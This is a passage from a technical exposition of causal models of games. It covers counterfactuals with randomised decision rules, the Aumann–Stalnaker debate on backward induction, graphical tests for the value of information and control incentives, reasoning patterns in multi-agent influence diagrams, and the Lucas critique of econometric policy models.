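They compare giving outside guidance to no agents, to one agent, and to every agent. Without guidance, the agents' decision rules depend on each other in a loop. For example, two robots that meet in a corridor can pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, but if they learn separately, one may settle on left and the other on right. One remedy is to train them together. Another is to guide either one or all of the agents, which removes the loop.

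Liu and colleagues report that the loops in the diagrams correctly indicated which learning methods would work in their experiments. The experiments used cooperative settings in which the agents share the main payoff. Where interests conflict, the guided agent may have to give up some of its own payoff. For example, a firm that got more from the equilibrium with universal degrees would need a reason to make the commitment that helps its workers.

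## What agents would have done

Suppose a worker did not go to university, and we want to know what would have happened if she had. An ordinary structural causal model answers this in three steps, by updating the distribution of the noise terms on the evidence, making the change and recalculating. This is harder in games for two reasons. The first step needs noise terms for the agents' decisions, but a decision rule gives only probabilities. And if agents can respond to the change, the modeller needs a way to determine which equilibrium they would have played.

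### Splitting a random choice

Suppose a firm hires half of all graduates who apply and half of all non-graduates. It has just rejected an applicant without a degree. Would it have hired her with one? That depends on how the firm randomises:

| How the firm decides | Chance that a degree would have got her the job |
|---|---|
| One coin toss per applicant, and heads means "hire" | 0 |
| One coin toss per applicant, and heads means "hire if no degree", tails "hire if degree" | 1 |
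| Two separate tosses, one for use if she has a degree and one if she doesn't | 1/2 |

All three procedures implement the same decision rule. Hammond and colleagues point out that a rule involving chance can usually be implemented by infinitely many procedures. Assuming that the firm is rational doesn't determine which one it uses, because its expected payoff is the same under all of them. The modeller has to choose which part of the firm's randomising stays fixed in the imagined world (the noise) and which part may change (the function that turns noise into an action).

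Hammond and colleagues use a version of the third procedure. Picture a cabinet of sealed envelopes, one for every combination of a decision rule that the firm could adopt and a situation that it could face. Each envelope contains an action, drawn independently of the others, with the probability that the rule gives to that action in that situation. The firm adopts a rule π, observes o, and does whatever it finds in the envelope for π and o. In symbols, the noise term for a decision D is a whole collection of independent variables E[π, o], with

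P(E[π, o] = d) = π(d | o)

and the agent's action is D = E[π, o]. All the chance is now in the envelopes. Fox proves that averaging over them gives back the original decision rule, so the game has the same equilibria as before. Another option would be to let each agent choose the distribution of her own noise. Hammond and colleagues decided against this because a change to her rule would then alter a noise term, which structural causal models don't allow.

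Independent envelopes fit the assumption that agents randomise afresh at each decision, but they lead to odd answers when a rule changes slightly. If the firm had hired 51% of each group instead of 50%, it would have been using a different rule with its own envelope, so the applicant it rejected would have had a 51% chance of being hired. If the firm instead drew a random number between 0 and 100 for each applicant and hired those with numbers below a cut-off, raising the cut-off from 50 to 51 would have given the rejected applicant only a 1/50 chance of being hired, because her number would have had to be between 50 and 51.

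The result is even stranger if the firm had raised the chance only for graduates. Because a decision rule covers both groups, this change also creates a new rule. The construction therefore gives the rejected non-graduate a fresh 50% chance, even though the firm treats non-graduates exactly as before. With the cut-off, the firm would still have rejected her.

Hammond and colleagues offer the construction for cases where the modeller knows nothing about how an agent randomises, and they note that many others would work. An investigator who knows that the firm uses a cut-off should include it in the model.

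In the job-market game, the choice of split affects the answer only if somebody's decision rule changes. In each equilibrium, the firm hires either every graduate or every non-graduate, so it only ever randomises about one of the two groups. An applicant's outcome therefore gives no information about the noise that would have decided her case if her education had been different.

### Carrying an equilibrium across worlds

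If agents can't respond to a change, they keep their policies, so the imagined world has the same equilibrium as the actual one. If they can respond, Hammond and colleagues consider two principles. Under the simplicity principle, the analyst solves the changed game from scratch and ignores which equilibrium the agents were playing. Under the closest possible world principle, she keeps every decision rule that the change leaves unaffected and recalculates the others.

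Suppose two neighbours drive along a narrow lane, and each gets 1 if both keep to the same side and 0 otherwise. A shopkeeper puts up a sign on one side and gets 1 for each neighbour who keeps to that side. The neighbours don't care about the sign. Both always keep left, and the sign is on the left. How many would have kept to the sign's side if the shopkeeper's policy had been to put it on the right?

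Solving the whole game again gives three answers for the expected number: 2 if the neighbours both keep right, 0 if they both keep left, and 1 if each tosses a coin. But we know that they keep left, and the sign doesn't influence that. Under the second principle, we retain this knowledge, so the answer is 0.

To find out which rules to keep, Hammond and colleagues give an algorithm that works through the mechanised graph:

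1. Keep every decision rule that the intervention doesn't set and can't reach by following arrows.
2. Put rules that depend on each other in a loop into one group, and order the groups so that each comes after the groups it depends on.
3. For each group that the intervention can reach, find the set of rational responses in the actual world, across all equilibria that fit the evidence. Find the corresponding set in the changed world, across all equilibria that agree with the rules kept so far.
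4. If the two sets are the same, keep that group's rules as well. Otherwise recalculate them.

The third step is there because an arrow shows only that a change could matter, not that it does.

A drawback of comparing whole sets is that the analyst may have to recalculate the rules even when the old behaviour is still an equilibrium. Suppose nobody in the original EffortVille goes to university, and we ask what would have happened if all the workers had been hard-working and both sides had known it. The old behaviour, with nobody at university and the firm hiring every non-graduate, is still an equilibrium. But the set of equilibria has changed, so under this criterion the analyst must recalculate both rules and include the equilibrium in which everybody goes. The answer becomes {4, 5}, although one might expect the closest possible world to be the one where people carry on as they were,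 which would give the worker 5.

Hammond and colleagues use the simplicity principle in the main part of their paper, partly because it is closer to earlier work on causal models with loops. Their definition of a counterfactual works with either. The answer is a set with one entry for each pair of policy profiles (π, π′) that meets three conditions:

- π is a rational outcome of the original game, and the evidence z has a probability above zero under it.
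- π′ is a rational outcome of the game after the intervention I.
- π and π′ agree on every decision rule that the chosen principle keeps.

For each pair, the analyst updates the noise under π and calculates the result under π′:

P(x after I | z) = sum over e of P(x after I | e, π′) × P(e | z, π)

Here e stands for the values of all the noise terms, and the sum becomes an integral if they are continuous. A random intervention, such as a lottery, adds its own noise term, and the formula averages over that as well.

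### Two questions about the worker

The worker did not go to university. What would her payoff have been if she had gone, without the firm knowing of any change?

The worker didn't go to university, so we can rule out the equilibria in which everyone goes. In the equilibria where nobody goes, we learn nothing about her temperament from her choice, so the answer is 5q − 3/2, the same as for a worker secretly forced to go. Here q is the firm's probability of hiring a graduate, which can be anything from 0 to 1.

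In the middle equilibrium, a third of non-graduates are hard-working and the firm hires every graduate, so her expected payoff would have been

5 − (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2) = 10/3

The full answer is the interval from −3/2 to 7/2, which already contains 10/3. Hammond and colleagues give only 7/2 in both the preprint and the journal version, and Fox's thesis repeats it. In the first family of equilibria, 7/2 is right only if the firm would certainly have hired a graduate. In the middle equilibrium, it would be right only if staying away from university revealed nothing about temperament, so 7/2 leaves out the update on that evidence.

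The next table compares three questions about a worker's expected payoff at university.

| Equilibrium | She went | Someone forced her to go | She stayed away, but what if she had gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes | – | 5q − 3/2 | 5q − 3/2 |
| Half of hard workers go | 4 | 7/2 | 10/3 |
| Everyone goes | 7/2 | 7/2 | – |

The last two columns give the same overall interval and differ only in the middle row. Workers who stay away in that equilibrium are lazier than average, so university would have suited them less. Their actual payoff is 4, and going would have lowered it by 2/3 on average, by 1 for a lazy worker and not at all for a hard worker.

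Fox's question about whether the firm would have hired a particular lazy worker if she had gone has a similar answer. In the middle equilibrium, the firm would certainly have hired her, and her payoff would have been 3. In the equilibria where nobody goes, the firm would have hired her with probability q, so the answer depends on its plan for graduates it never meets.

If everybody had been obliged to go to university and the firm had known, it would have hired every graduate, so q would no longer be uncertain. The policy doesn't change this worker's temperament, so what we learned about it still applies. Her expected payoff would have been 7/2 if nobody used to go and 10/3 if half the hard workers did.

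The second question is about a policy. If the worker's rule had been always to go instead of never to go, and the firm had known, what would her payoff have been? Only the first family of equilibria contains the rule "never go". When workers never go, the firm must hire every non-graduate but can plan anything for graduates, and when they always go, it must hire every graduate but can plan anything for non-graduates. Because these best responses differ, even the closest possible world principle requires a new decision rule for the firm. Both principles give the worker 5 − 3/2 = 7/2, compared with the 5 she actually gets.

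### Moves that rational players never reach

The firm's plan for graduates it never meets is an example of a problem that game theorists argued about for years before anyone defined structural causal games. The usual setting is the centipede game, in which two players take turns to end the game or pass. Here is a version with three moves:

| How the game ends | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
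| Alice takes at move 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Alice passes, Bob takes at move 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both pass, Alice takes at move 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Nobody takes | 2 | 4 |

Backward induction solves the game from the end:

1. At move 3, Alice would take, because 3 is more than 2.
2. At move 2, Bob would expect this, so he would take, because 2 is more than 1.
3. At move 1, Alice expects Bob to take, so she takes, because 1 is more than 0.

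Alice therefore takes at once, although if play reached move 3, she would get three times as much and the other player would do at least as well. The economist Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that play must end this way if the players' rationality is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The theorem covers all games of perfect information, in which each player sees every earlier move. Capretta proved it again in the proof checker Coq in *Common Knowledge as a Coinductive Modality*, so the dispute is about what its assumptions mean.

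The second premise is the controversial one. Bob gets to move only if Alice passes at move 1, which a rational Alice supposedly never does. If she did pass, he might no longer expect her to be rational at move 3. If he gave probability r to her passing again, passing would be worth 4r + (1 − r) = 1 + 3r to him, which is more than 2 when r is above 1/3.

Robert Stalnaker's *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996) examines this kind of reasoning. Stalnaker observed that a player who deliberates has to consider situations she knows will never occur, including how her possible actions would change other people's beliefs. He proved that common knowledge of rationality does not imply the backward-induction solution, which appears to directly contradict Aumann.

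Halpern (2016), in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, a reprint of a 2001 paper, explains how Aumann and Stalnaker can both be right. Both require what Halpern calls substantive rationality, which means that at every point in the game, if the player were to reach it, she would be rational there, but they interpret the "if" differently.

Changing the payoffs makes the difference easier to see. Suppose each player gets 2 if Alice stops at move 1, 1 if Bob stops at move 2, 0 if Alice stops at move 3, and 3 if nobody stops. By backward induction, nobody stops. But Alice might instead stop at move 1 because she knows that Bob would stop at move 2. Bob knows before the game starts that Alice would continue at move 3. But if she didn't stop at move 1, he would decide that she was erratic and expect her to stop at move 3.

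On Aumann's reading, we judge Bob's plan by what he knows at the start. He knows that Alice would carry on at move 3, so planning to stop is irrational because it would get him 1 instead of 3. The players' rationality therefore isn't common knowledge, and the theorem doesn't apply. On Stalnaker's reading, we judge the plan by what Bob would believe if his turn came. He would then expect 0 from carrying on and 1 from stopping, so the plan is rational. Alice is rational too, since she prefers 2 to 1. All of this can be common knowledge even though the players end up with 2 each instead of 3.

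The two readings agree if an unexpected move by Alice can't change what Bob believes about her later moves. This is plausible if he would treat the move as an accidental slip, as in trembling-hand perfection, but less plausible if he would treat it as evidence of how she thinks. In *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, Balkenborg and Winter found that backward induction in Aumann's framework requires players to know that others are rational at later moves, but not that they were rational at earlier ones. Bob can therefore accept that Alice has just made a mistake and still reason backward from move 3.

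The outcome of the centipede game itself doesn't depend on this dispute. *On the Centipede Game* (Aumann, 1998) shows that Alice takes at once even under the weaker assumption that it is common knowledge at the start that players will choose rationally at the points they actually reach. If she passed under this assumption, play would actually reach Bob's move, so he would have no reason to be surprised. He would know that Alice would take at move 3, so he would take at move 2. Alice could work this out beforehand and would prefer to take at move 1.

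What Bob would have done after a pass remains open. The economist Ken Binmore questioned backward induction in 1987. He maintains that rational players would not necessarily follow it after someone had departed from it, and he believes this view is now generally accepted.

A structural causal game supports neither reading, because its answers don't come from a theory of what Bob would have concluded about Alice. In every Nash equilibrium of the centipede game, Alice takes at once, and Bob may plan to pass with any probability up to 1/3. Above that, passing at move 1 would give Alice more than 1. If someone had secretly made her pass, Bob would have followed his plan, so the chance that he would have passed is anywhere from 0 to 1/3. Requiring subgame perfection reduces it to 0.

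If a modeller thinks Bob would draw conclusions from Alice's pass, the modeller can add them to the game. Suppose there is a 1/10 chance that Alice always passes, and Bob knows this. In equilibrium, a rational Alice passes at move 1 with probability 2/9. Overall, Alice then passes at move 1 with probability 3/10, and a third of those passes come from the Alice who always passes. That makes r equal to 1/3, so Bob is indifferent. He passes with probability 1/3, which makes the rational Alice indifferent at move 1. Play now reaches Bob's move with positive probability, so Bayes' rule determines his beliefs there.

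### Can data support a counterfactual?

The statistician Philip Dawid objects to counterfactuals in general. Nobody can observe what would have happened to a patient under a treatment she didn't receive. In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals*, Dawid (2000) argued that assumptions about such outcomes are therefore untestable, even though conclusions may depend on them. The firm that hires half of each group is an example. Its records can't distinguish the three ways of tossing coins, so the answer about the rejected applicant could be 0, 1/2 or 1.

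Dawid argues that counterfactuals are unnecessary, and potentially misleading, for inferring the likely effects of an action. Dawid (2014) prefers a small extension of standard statistics to methods that introduce deterministic functions, and Dawid (2021), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, treats causal inference as a way to help someone make a decision. For a government deciding whether to hold a university lottery, a plain causal game without the envelopes is enough. Questions about who was to blame for a particular outcome are harder to rephrase as decision problems.

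Pearl (2000) replied that counterfactuals carry as clear an empirical message as scientific laws do. The job-market game supports him to some extent, because data could in principle confirm the figure of 10/3. Suppose a researcher in the middle equilibrium secretly sends a random sample of workers to university and finds that they get 7/2 on average. She also observes that a quarter of workers go by choice and get 4. If being sent makes no difference to workers who would have gone anyway, the average for the rest, m, must satisfy

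1/4 × 4 + 3/4 × m = 7/2

so m = 10/3. She has measured a counterfactual average without knowing anybody's noise term. The one assumption that she can't check directly is that the workers who would have gone anyway fare the same when she sends them.

Data can also narrow an answer to a range. Suppose a firm that sees only degrees hires 90% of graduates and 50% of non-graduates. Of 100 applicants without degrees, it rejects 50. If all 100 had degrees, it would have rejected about 10. Even if those 10 were all among the 50, the other 40 would have got the job with a degree. The chance that a degree would have helped a rejected non-graduate is therefore between 80% and 100%, however the firm randomises. If the firm instead hires half of each group, the range is 0 to 100%, and Dawid's objection applies in full.

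Sometimes an investigator can observe the noise directly. In Hammond and colleagues' version of the job market, the firm uses an automated hiring system. If the system uses a random number generator and the firm has stored the seed (the number that fixes the generator's whole sequence), the investigator can rerun the rejected application with a degree added. The code then determines which of the three coin-tossing procedures is right. She can't do this when a human recruiter made the decision on a whim.

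## The value of information and influence among several agents

The firm in the job-market game can't see an applicant's temperament, and the value of that information is how much the firm would gain from seeing it. When nobody else reacts, information can't make an agent worse off, because the agent can always ignore it. When other agents do react, information can make an agent worse off, depending on what the others know.

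In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) define four kinds of incentive for one agent with one decision and prove a graphical test for each. A variable passes a test if and only if at least one model with the given graph gives the agent the corresponding incentive.

### One agent with one decision

The value of information is how much an agent's best expected payoff rises when it can observe a variable before deciding. The job market becomes a single-agent problem if the worker's rule is fixed at "never go to university". The firm then hires everyone and gets 1/2. If it could see temperament, it would hire only the hard workers and get 1/2 × 3 = 3/2, so the information is worth 1.

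The test first adds an arrow from the variable to the decision. The variable can't be a descendant of the decision, because the arrow would then create a loop. The information can have value only if the variable is not d-separated from the payoffs that the decision affects, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. Temperament passes the test because it affects profit directly.

An agent has a response incentive on a variable if every optimal policy makes the decision depend on that variable, directly or indirectly. In Everitt and colleagues' example, a university's system predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which high school an applicant attended, which affects the quality of her education and therefore her grades. Gender affects none of these. The system therefore has a response incentive on race, even though it never observes race,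 but not on gender.

The test for a response incentive starts by deleting the arrow into the decision from any observation that fails the value-of-information test, which here is gender. A response incentive is possible if a directed path still leads from the variable to the decision, as in race → school → prediction. While the system can see the school, race has no value as information, even though the predictions depend on race. Hiding the school removes this path and makes race valuable information, because nothing else the system sees is informative about an applicant's schooling.

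The value of control is how much the agent's best expected payoff would rise if it could also choose how a variable is set. A firm that could make every worker hard-working would get 3 instead of 1/2, so control over temperament is worth 5/2, even though the firm has no way to change it. Control can have value if a directed path leads from the variable to the payoff after the same deletions.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable when its payoff depends on how its decision influences that variable. Suppose a website can show its readers a calm post or an outraged one. In a calm mood, 40% of readers would click on the calm post and 30% on the outraged one. But the outraged post makes them angry, which adds 20 percentage points, so the site shows it and 50% click. If readers saw the outraged post but stayed in the mood the calm one would have produced, only 30% would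 click. The site therefore has an instrumental control incentive over its readers' mood.

The formal definition uses the same kind of nested counterfactual. It gives a variable X the value X would have had under some other action, while the agent's actual action keeps all its other effects. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, this changes its expected payoff for at least one possible observation. The graph allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to the payoff. *MONA* (2025) applies this test to a learning system one action at a time. The incentive differs from an intention, which, as *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) points out, concerns why an agent chose its policy.

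Because the tests use only the graph, they can't show which of two incentives is stronger.

### Selling an asset of unknown quality

A seller may offer an asset to a buyer at a fixed price of 50. The asset is equally likely to be of low or high quality. A low-quality asset is worth 0 to the seller and 20 to the buyer, and a high-quality asset is worth 60 to the seller and 100 to the buyer, so the buyer always values it more.

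If neither the seller nor the buyer knows the quality, the seller expects 30 from keeping the asset and sells it for 50. The buyer pays 50 for something worth 60 to them on average.

Now suppose the seller learns the quality, and the buyer knows that she has. A high-quality asset is worth more than 50 to the seller, so she would offer only a low-quality one. The buyer concludes that anything on offer is worth 20 and refuses it.

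If the seller learns the quality secretly, the buyer still accepts. The seller then sells a low-quality asset at a gain of 50 and keeps a high-quality one, for an average gain of 25.

| | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither knows the quality | 20 | 10 |
| Seller knows, and the buyer is aware of it | 0 | 0 |
| Seller knows, and the buyer is unaware of it | 25 | −15 |

The same information is worth −20 to the seller if the buyer knows that she has it and +5 if he doesn't.

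The buyer may refuse to trade merely because he suspects that the seller is informed. Suppose he thinks the seller is informed with probability k. An uninformed seller offers the asset whatever its quality, and an informed one offers it only if the quality is low, so the chance that an offered asset is of high quality is (1 − k)/(2 − k). The buyer needs this chance to be at least 3/8, so k can be at most 2/5. If k is higher, he refuses, and even an uninformed seller gains nothing. If k is lower, trade continues, and learning the quality still raises the seller's gain from 20 to 25.

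The game theorist Abraham Neyman argued in 1991 that information can harm a player only if the other players know she has received it and react. If they don't know, they can't change their policies because of it, so she can do at least as well as before by ignoring it.

Jean-Pierre Ponssard studied the value of information in competitive situations in 1976. In a zero-sum game between two players, information can't hurt the player who receives it, even if her opponent knows she has it. She can still play her old equilibrium policy, which guarantees her the old payoff whatever he does. The seller has no such guarantee, because her gain depends on whether the buyer is willing to trade.

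Information can also hurt people when everybody receives it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed this in 1971 for information that arrives before people can share a risk. Two farmers who don't know whose field the hail will hit can agree to split the loss. If a reliable forecast comes out before they agree, the farmer whose field is safe will refuse. Before the forecast, both farmers would have preferred not to have one.

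In the asset sale, the harmful information is about the world, but it can also be about another player's move. Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output, with no costs. If they choose their outputs at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If the second firm sees the first one's output before choosing, and the first firm knows this, the first produces 6, the second produces 3, and the second earns 9. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) start from cases like this, where moving first is an advantage, in *Value of information in noncooperative games*. They prove that in almost every game, some small change would give a player more information and a lower payoff, unless the modeller restricts the possible changes in advance.

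*Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) includes a game in which one player can pay for a chance to see the other's move. When the price is low, the other player chooses a safe option more often, and both end up worse off. The first player would rather not have the information, or would commit to ignoring it if that were possible. The seller could similarly commit to ignoring a valuation report by leaving it in a sealed envelope that the buyer can inspect.

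### Incentives that depend on the equilibrium

Defining an incentive in a game requires two further specifications. The first is whether the other agents know about the agent's new observation, which is represented by an extra arrow. If the arrow is visible to everyone, the modeller solves the game again with it and compares the agent's payoffs in the new and old equilibria. If it is visible only to her, the modeller keeps the other agents' policies from an old equilibrium and lets only her choose again. The value of secret information, measured this way, is never negative.

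The second specification is whether the claim must hold in some equilibria or in all of them. When neither side knows the asset's quality, there is another Nash equilibrium in which the seller never offers the asset, the buyer would refuse it if she did, and the seller gains 0. Once she is known to be informed, she gains 0 in every equilibrium. Information that the buyer knows she has therefore reduces her gain by either 20 or 0, depending on the equilibrium, while secret information increases it by either 5 or 0. Known information doesn't help her in any equilibrium, but it hurts her only in some.

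If the firm in the job market could see temperament as well as degrees, it would hire exactly the hard workers and get 3/2 in every equilibrium. It gets 1/2 in every equilibrium without this information, so the information is worth 1 whether or not the worker knows the firm has it. The worker's expected payoff falls from at least 7/2 to 5/2, or to 2 if hard workers still go to university because the firm would reject any who didn't.

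Gaining control can hurt an agent, just as gaining information can. In the commitment game, a leader who was bound to play bottom got 3, because the follower then played right. Suppose a machine makes the leader's move and is fixed at bottom. If the leader gains control of the machine and the follower knows it, the leader plays top, the follower switches to left, and the leader's payoff falls to 2, so control is worth −1. If the follower doesn't know, the follower still plays right, and the leader plays top and gets 4, so control is worth +1.

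The definition of a response incentive is ambiguous when there are several agents. In the middle equilibrium of the job market, the firm favours graduates, all of whom are hard-working, so its decisions respond to temperament. Given the worker's policy, the firm would earn the same 1/2 by hiring everybody, so it has no response incentive in the single-agent sense. But the equilibrium holds only if the firm responds, because otherwise no worker would go to university. A modeller therefore has to say whether "every optimal policy" means every best response to the others' current policies or every policy that the agent follows in some equilibrium.

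The worker's instrumental control incentive on hiring also varies. Where everyone goes to university, a worker who stayed away would be hired with probability at most 3/5, so her influence on the firm's decision is worth at least 2 to her. Where nobody goes, the incentive depends on the firm's plan for graduates. If the firm would hire all of them, as it does non-graduates, her choice doesn't affect whether she gets the job.

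### Four reasons to care about a decision

Pfeffer and Gal (2007) start instead from the decision. In *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, they identify four reasons an agent would care about it, each of which corresponds to a set of paths in a multi-agent influence diagram. In what follows, Alice is the agent who is deciding and Bob is the other agent.

| Pattern | How Alice's decision affects her payoff | Example |
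|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | Without going through anyone else's decision | A worker finds university unpleasant |
| Manipulation | It changes Bob's payoff, so he acts differently | A shop owner sets a salesman's commission |
| Signalling | It tells Bob something that Alice knows and that matters to both | A hard worker gets a degree |
| Revealing or denying | It controls whether Bob learns something | A house owner lets a surveyor in |

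In the last three patterns, Alice's decision influences Bob's, and his decision affects her payoff. Manipulation also requires her decision to affect his payoff by a path that doesn't go through his decision. The salesman's commission does this because it changes what a sale is worth to him.

Signalling requires Alice to have the information herself, as when a worker knows her temperament and acts on it. Revealing does not, so a house owner can reveal the condition of the foundations even though she may know nothing about them. The owner's decision and the condition of the foundations both affect the surveyor's report, which makes the report a collider. When a buyer reads it, this opens the path from the owner's decision to the condition of the house, and from there to the buyer's payoff.

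A decision can fit several patterns. Going to university, for example, affects the worker directly and is also a signal. In the asset sale, the seller's offer becomes a signal only once she knows the asset's quality, whether or not she wants it to.

A player can also gain by revealing information to an opponent who is merely cautious. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) gives an example in which one player judges each move by the worst outcome that might follow. Without any disclosure, this cautious player moves right and the other player gets 2. If the other player reveals information that rules out some outcomes, left looks safer to the cautious player, and the other player gets 3.

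Pfeffer and Gal prove that the four patterns cover every case in which an agent cares about a decision, provided that all agents use "well-distinguishing" strategies, in which they treat two observations differently only if the difference matters to them. Conversely, if a decision fits one of the patterns, some choice of payoffs and probabilities makes the agent care about it.

The job market shows why the condition is necessary. If university cost every worker 1, the middle equilibrium would still be a Nash equilibrium. Hard and lazy workers would both be indifferent about going, so half of the hard workers and none of the lazy ones could still go. But temperament would no longer affect the worker's payoff, so she would have no reason to act on it. If she is well-distinguishing, she ignores it. The firm then learns nothing from a degree and treats all applicants alike, so nobody goes to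 university.

Antos and Pfeffer (2012), in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, use the theorem to simplify games. Their algorithm substitutes a random choice for each decision that fits none of the patterns, deletes observations that agents can ignore, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The order of these changes doesn't affect the result, and every equilibrium of the simplified game gives an equilibrium of the original.

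Simplifying a game can also remove some of its equilibria. *Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2008) shows this with a card game. Alice sees a card that is high, middle or low and tells Bob something about it. Bob gets 30 if he guesses the card correctly. Alice gets 10, 5 or 1 if he guesses high, middle or low, whatever the card is. She therefore has no reason to tell the truth, and the algorithm removes her message. But in one equilibrium of the original game, she always says "high" and he believes her. He is right a third of the time, as he would be with any guess, and she gets 10. If he guesses at random, she gets 16/3 on average (the paper prints 17/3). The simplified game loses the equilibrium in which he listens to her, although he could produce the same result by always guessing high.

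Reasoning patterns have practical uses even when nobody solves the game. Antos and Pfeffer (2009), in *Using Reasoning Patterns to Help Humans Solve Complex Games*, used them to generate advice for people playing a repeated principal-agent game, and the people who received it did better than those who didn't. Antos and Pfeffer (2011), in *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games*, extended the theory to games in which the players disagree about which game they are playing. In their example, two members of an intelligence agency may be working against it. An investigator can look for members whose position allows manipulation, signalling or revealing-denying, without calculating every equilibrium.

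### How far the graphical tests extend

The results so far cover the following cases:

| Setting | Proved | Open |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, one decision | Exact tests for all four incentives | – |
| One agent, several decisions, sufficient recall | Exact test for the value of observing chance variables | Exact tests for the other three incentives |
| One agent, several decisions, insufficient recall | A test that finds some worthless observations | Whether it finds all that the graph can rule out |
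| Several agents | Which decisions can matter, under well-distinguishing strategies | Exact tests for incentives when the others can react |

With several decisions, deleting one worthless observation can make another one worthless, so the test has to be repeated. In *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022) prove that any chance variable whose arrow remains after these deletions has positive value in some model. "Soluble" is another name for sufficient recall.

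The theorem does not cover an agent's memory of its own past decisions. If an agent makes two choices and its payoff depends only on the pair, it can plan both in advance, so remembering the first choice has no value, but the test does not detect this.

An agent that forgets what it saw gains more from remembering its earlier choices, because those choices can record what it saw. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) describes a decision-maker who sees a coin, makes a first choice, and later has to name the coin's side while remembering only that choice. If the agent makes a different first choice for each side, it is always right instead of half the time. An earlier criterion by Lee and Bareinboim can identify worthless observations in problems of this kind. Carey and colleagues prove that one of its conditions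 is necessary, but it is not yet known whether the others are.

Hammond and colleagues left extending the four incentives to games for future work, and as of late 2026 no one appears to have produced a general set of tests. Their accompanying software, PyCID, does not compute these incentives for games either. According to Fox, it computes incentives for single-agent diagrams and reasoning patterns for games.

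Part of the extension is straightforward because, if the other agents keep their policies, their decisions behave like chance variables, and an agent with one decision is back in the single-agent case. An incentive that the tests rule out is therefore absent in every equilibrium, and an incentive that they allow occurs in some equilibrium of some game with the same graph. Such a game can be constructed by giving the other agents constant payoffs, so that any policy the example requires of them is a best response. But this construction relies on indifferent agents happening to act in the right way, which well-distinguishing strategies rule out, and it does not show what holds in every equilibrium.

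The relevance test for mechanisms shows whether an agent's decision rule matters to anyone else's. If it doesn't, the others have no reason to respond to what the agent learns, even if they can. As long as they stay in the same equilibrium, information they know the agent has is worth as much to the agent as secret information and can't hurt. For example, a farmer whose choice of crop affects no one else can read the weather forecast openly. Information can also help an agent whose decision rule does matter to others, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The firm's hiring rule matters a great deal to the worker, and the firm still gains from seeing the worker's temperament.

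Mishra and colleagues call a change "incentive invariant" if it leaves the arrows between mechanisms unchanged, and they propose that designers look for this property when hiding or revealing information. An incentive-invariant change can still change behaviour. In the asset sale, the seller's rule matters to the buyer's rule before the seller learns the quality, because it determines whether the buyer ever sees an offer. It still matters afterwards, and no other arrow between mechanisms appears or disappears, so telling the seller the quality is incentive invariant. Yet trade stops if the buyer knows that the seller has been told.

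## The Lucas critique

In the early 1970s, governments used large forecasting models to compare economic policies. Each model was a set of equations for spending, investment, wages and prices that economists had fitted to past data. These models implied that a country could have permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that the models could not support this conclusion, or any other about an untried policy, however well they forecast. His reason was that people who know a policy has changed may change their behaviour. For the same reason, a firm's old hiring rates are a poor guide to the effects of a university lottery.

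### The argument and its forerunners

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People's decision rules, such as how much to spend or produce in each situation, depend on the policy they expect to face.
2. The equations that economists estimate from past data mix these decision rules with things that policy does not affect, such as technology and tastes.
3. A new policy is a new rule for the government's actions, and people come to know it.
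4. So people adopt new decision rules, and the estimated equations shift.

Lucas concludes that "any change in policy" will alter the equations. That is a little too strong, because some policies don't affect some decisions. The argument also doesn't show how large the shift will be, which is what much of the later debate is about.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. If firms think the credit is permanent, they buy somewhat more. If they think it will soon end, they hurry to buy while it lasts. Earlier estimates had treated every credit as permanent. Lucas calculated that a credit that lasts one year on average, and returns after five years on average, would raise the amount of equipment firms want by about 4.5 times as much when it came into force as a permanent credit would. The tax rate is the same in both cases, and only expectations differ.

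A model can fail in this way and still forecast well. Forecasters regularly re-estimated their equations and adjusted them for recent errors, which kept their forecasts close to the truth for a few months ahead. These corrections don't show what a different policy would do over many years.

Economists had seen the general problem before Lucas. In 1944 Trygve Haavelmo called a relation autonomous if it would survive changes elsewhere in the system. For example, a driver can measure exactly how a car's speed depends on the pressure on the accelerator, but that relation may fail if the engine changes. Jacob Marschak explained in 1953 that a forecaster doesn't need to know the structure behind the data as long as it stays the same, but a government that plans to change the structure may need to. Lucas credited Marschak and Jan Tinbergen with anticipating much of his criticism. He stressed that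 economic relations lack autonomy partly because they contain people's forecasts of policy.

### From 2 per cent inflation to 6

Lucas's best-known example concerns inflation and output. A firm sees the price of its own product rise. If customers want more of that product, it pays to produce more. If all prices are rising together, it doesn't. Firms therefore produce more than normal only when inflation is higher than they expected. In the simplest case, with everything in percentages,

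output above normal = inflation − expected inflation

Suppose inflation has varied around an average of 2, and firms expect 2. An economist who runs a regression on these data finds that output above normal equals inflation minus 2. She predicts that inflation of 6 would raise output by 4.

She is right about a single surprise, since 6 − 2 = 4. But suppose the central bank announces that inflation will average 6 from now on, and firms believe it. They then expect 6, and output rises by 6 − 6 = 0. The 2 in her equation was the firms' expectation under the old policy, not a constant.

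The slope of the equation can change as well. A firm has to guess how much of a rise in its own price is due to general inflation, and it attributes more to general inflation when that is more volatile. In Lucas's model,

slope = β × τ² / (σ² + τ²)

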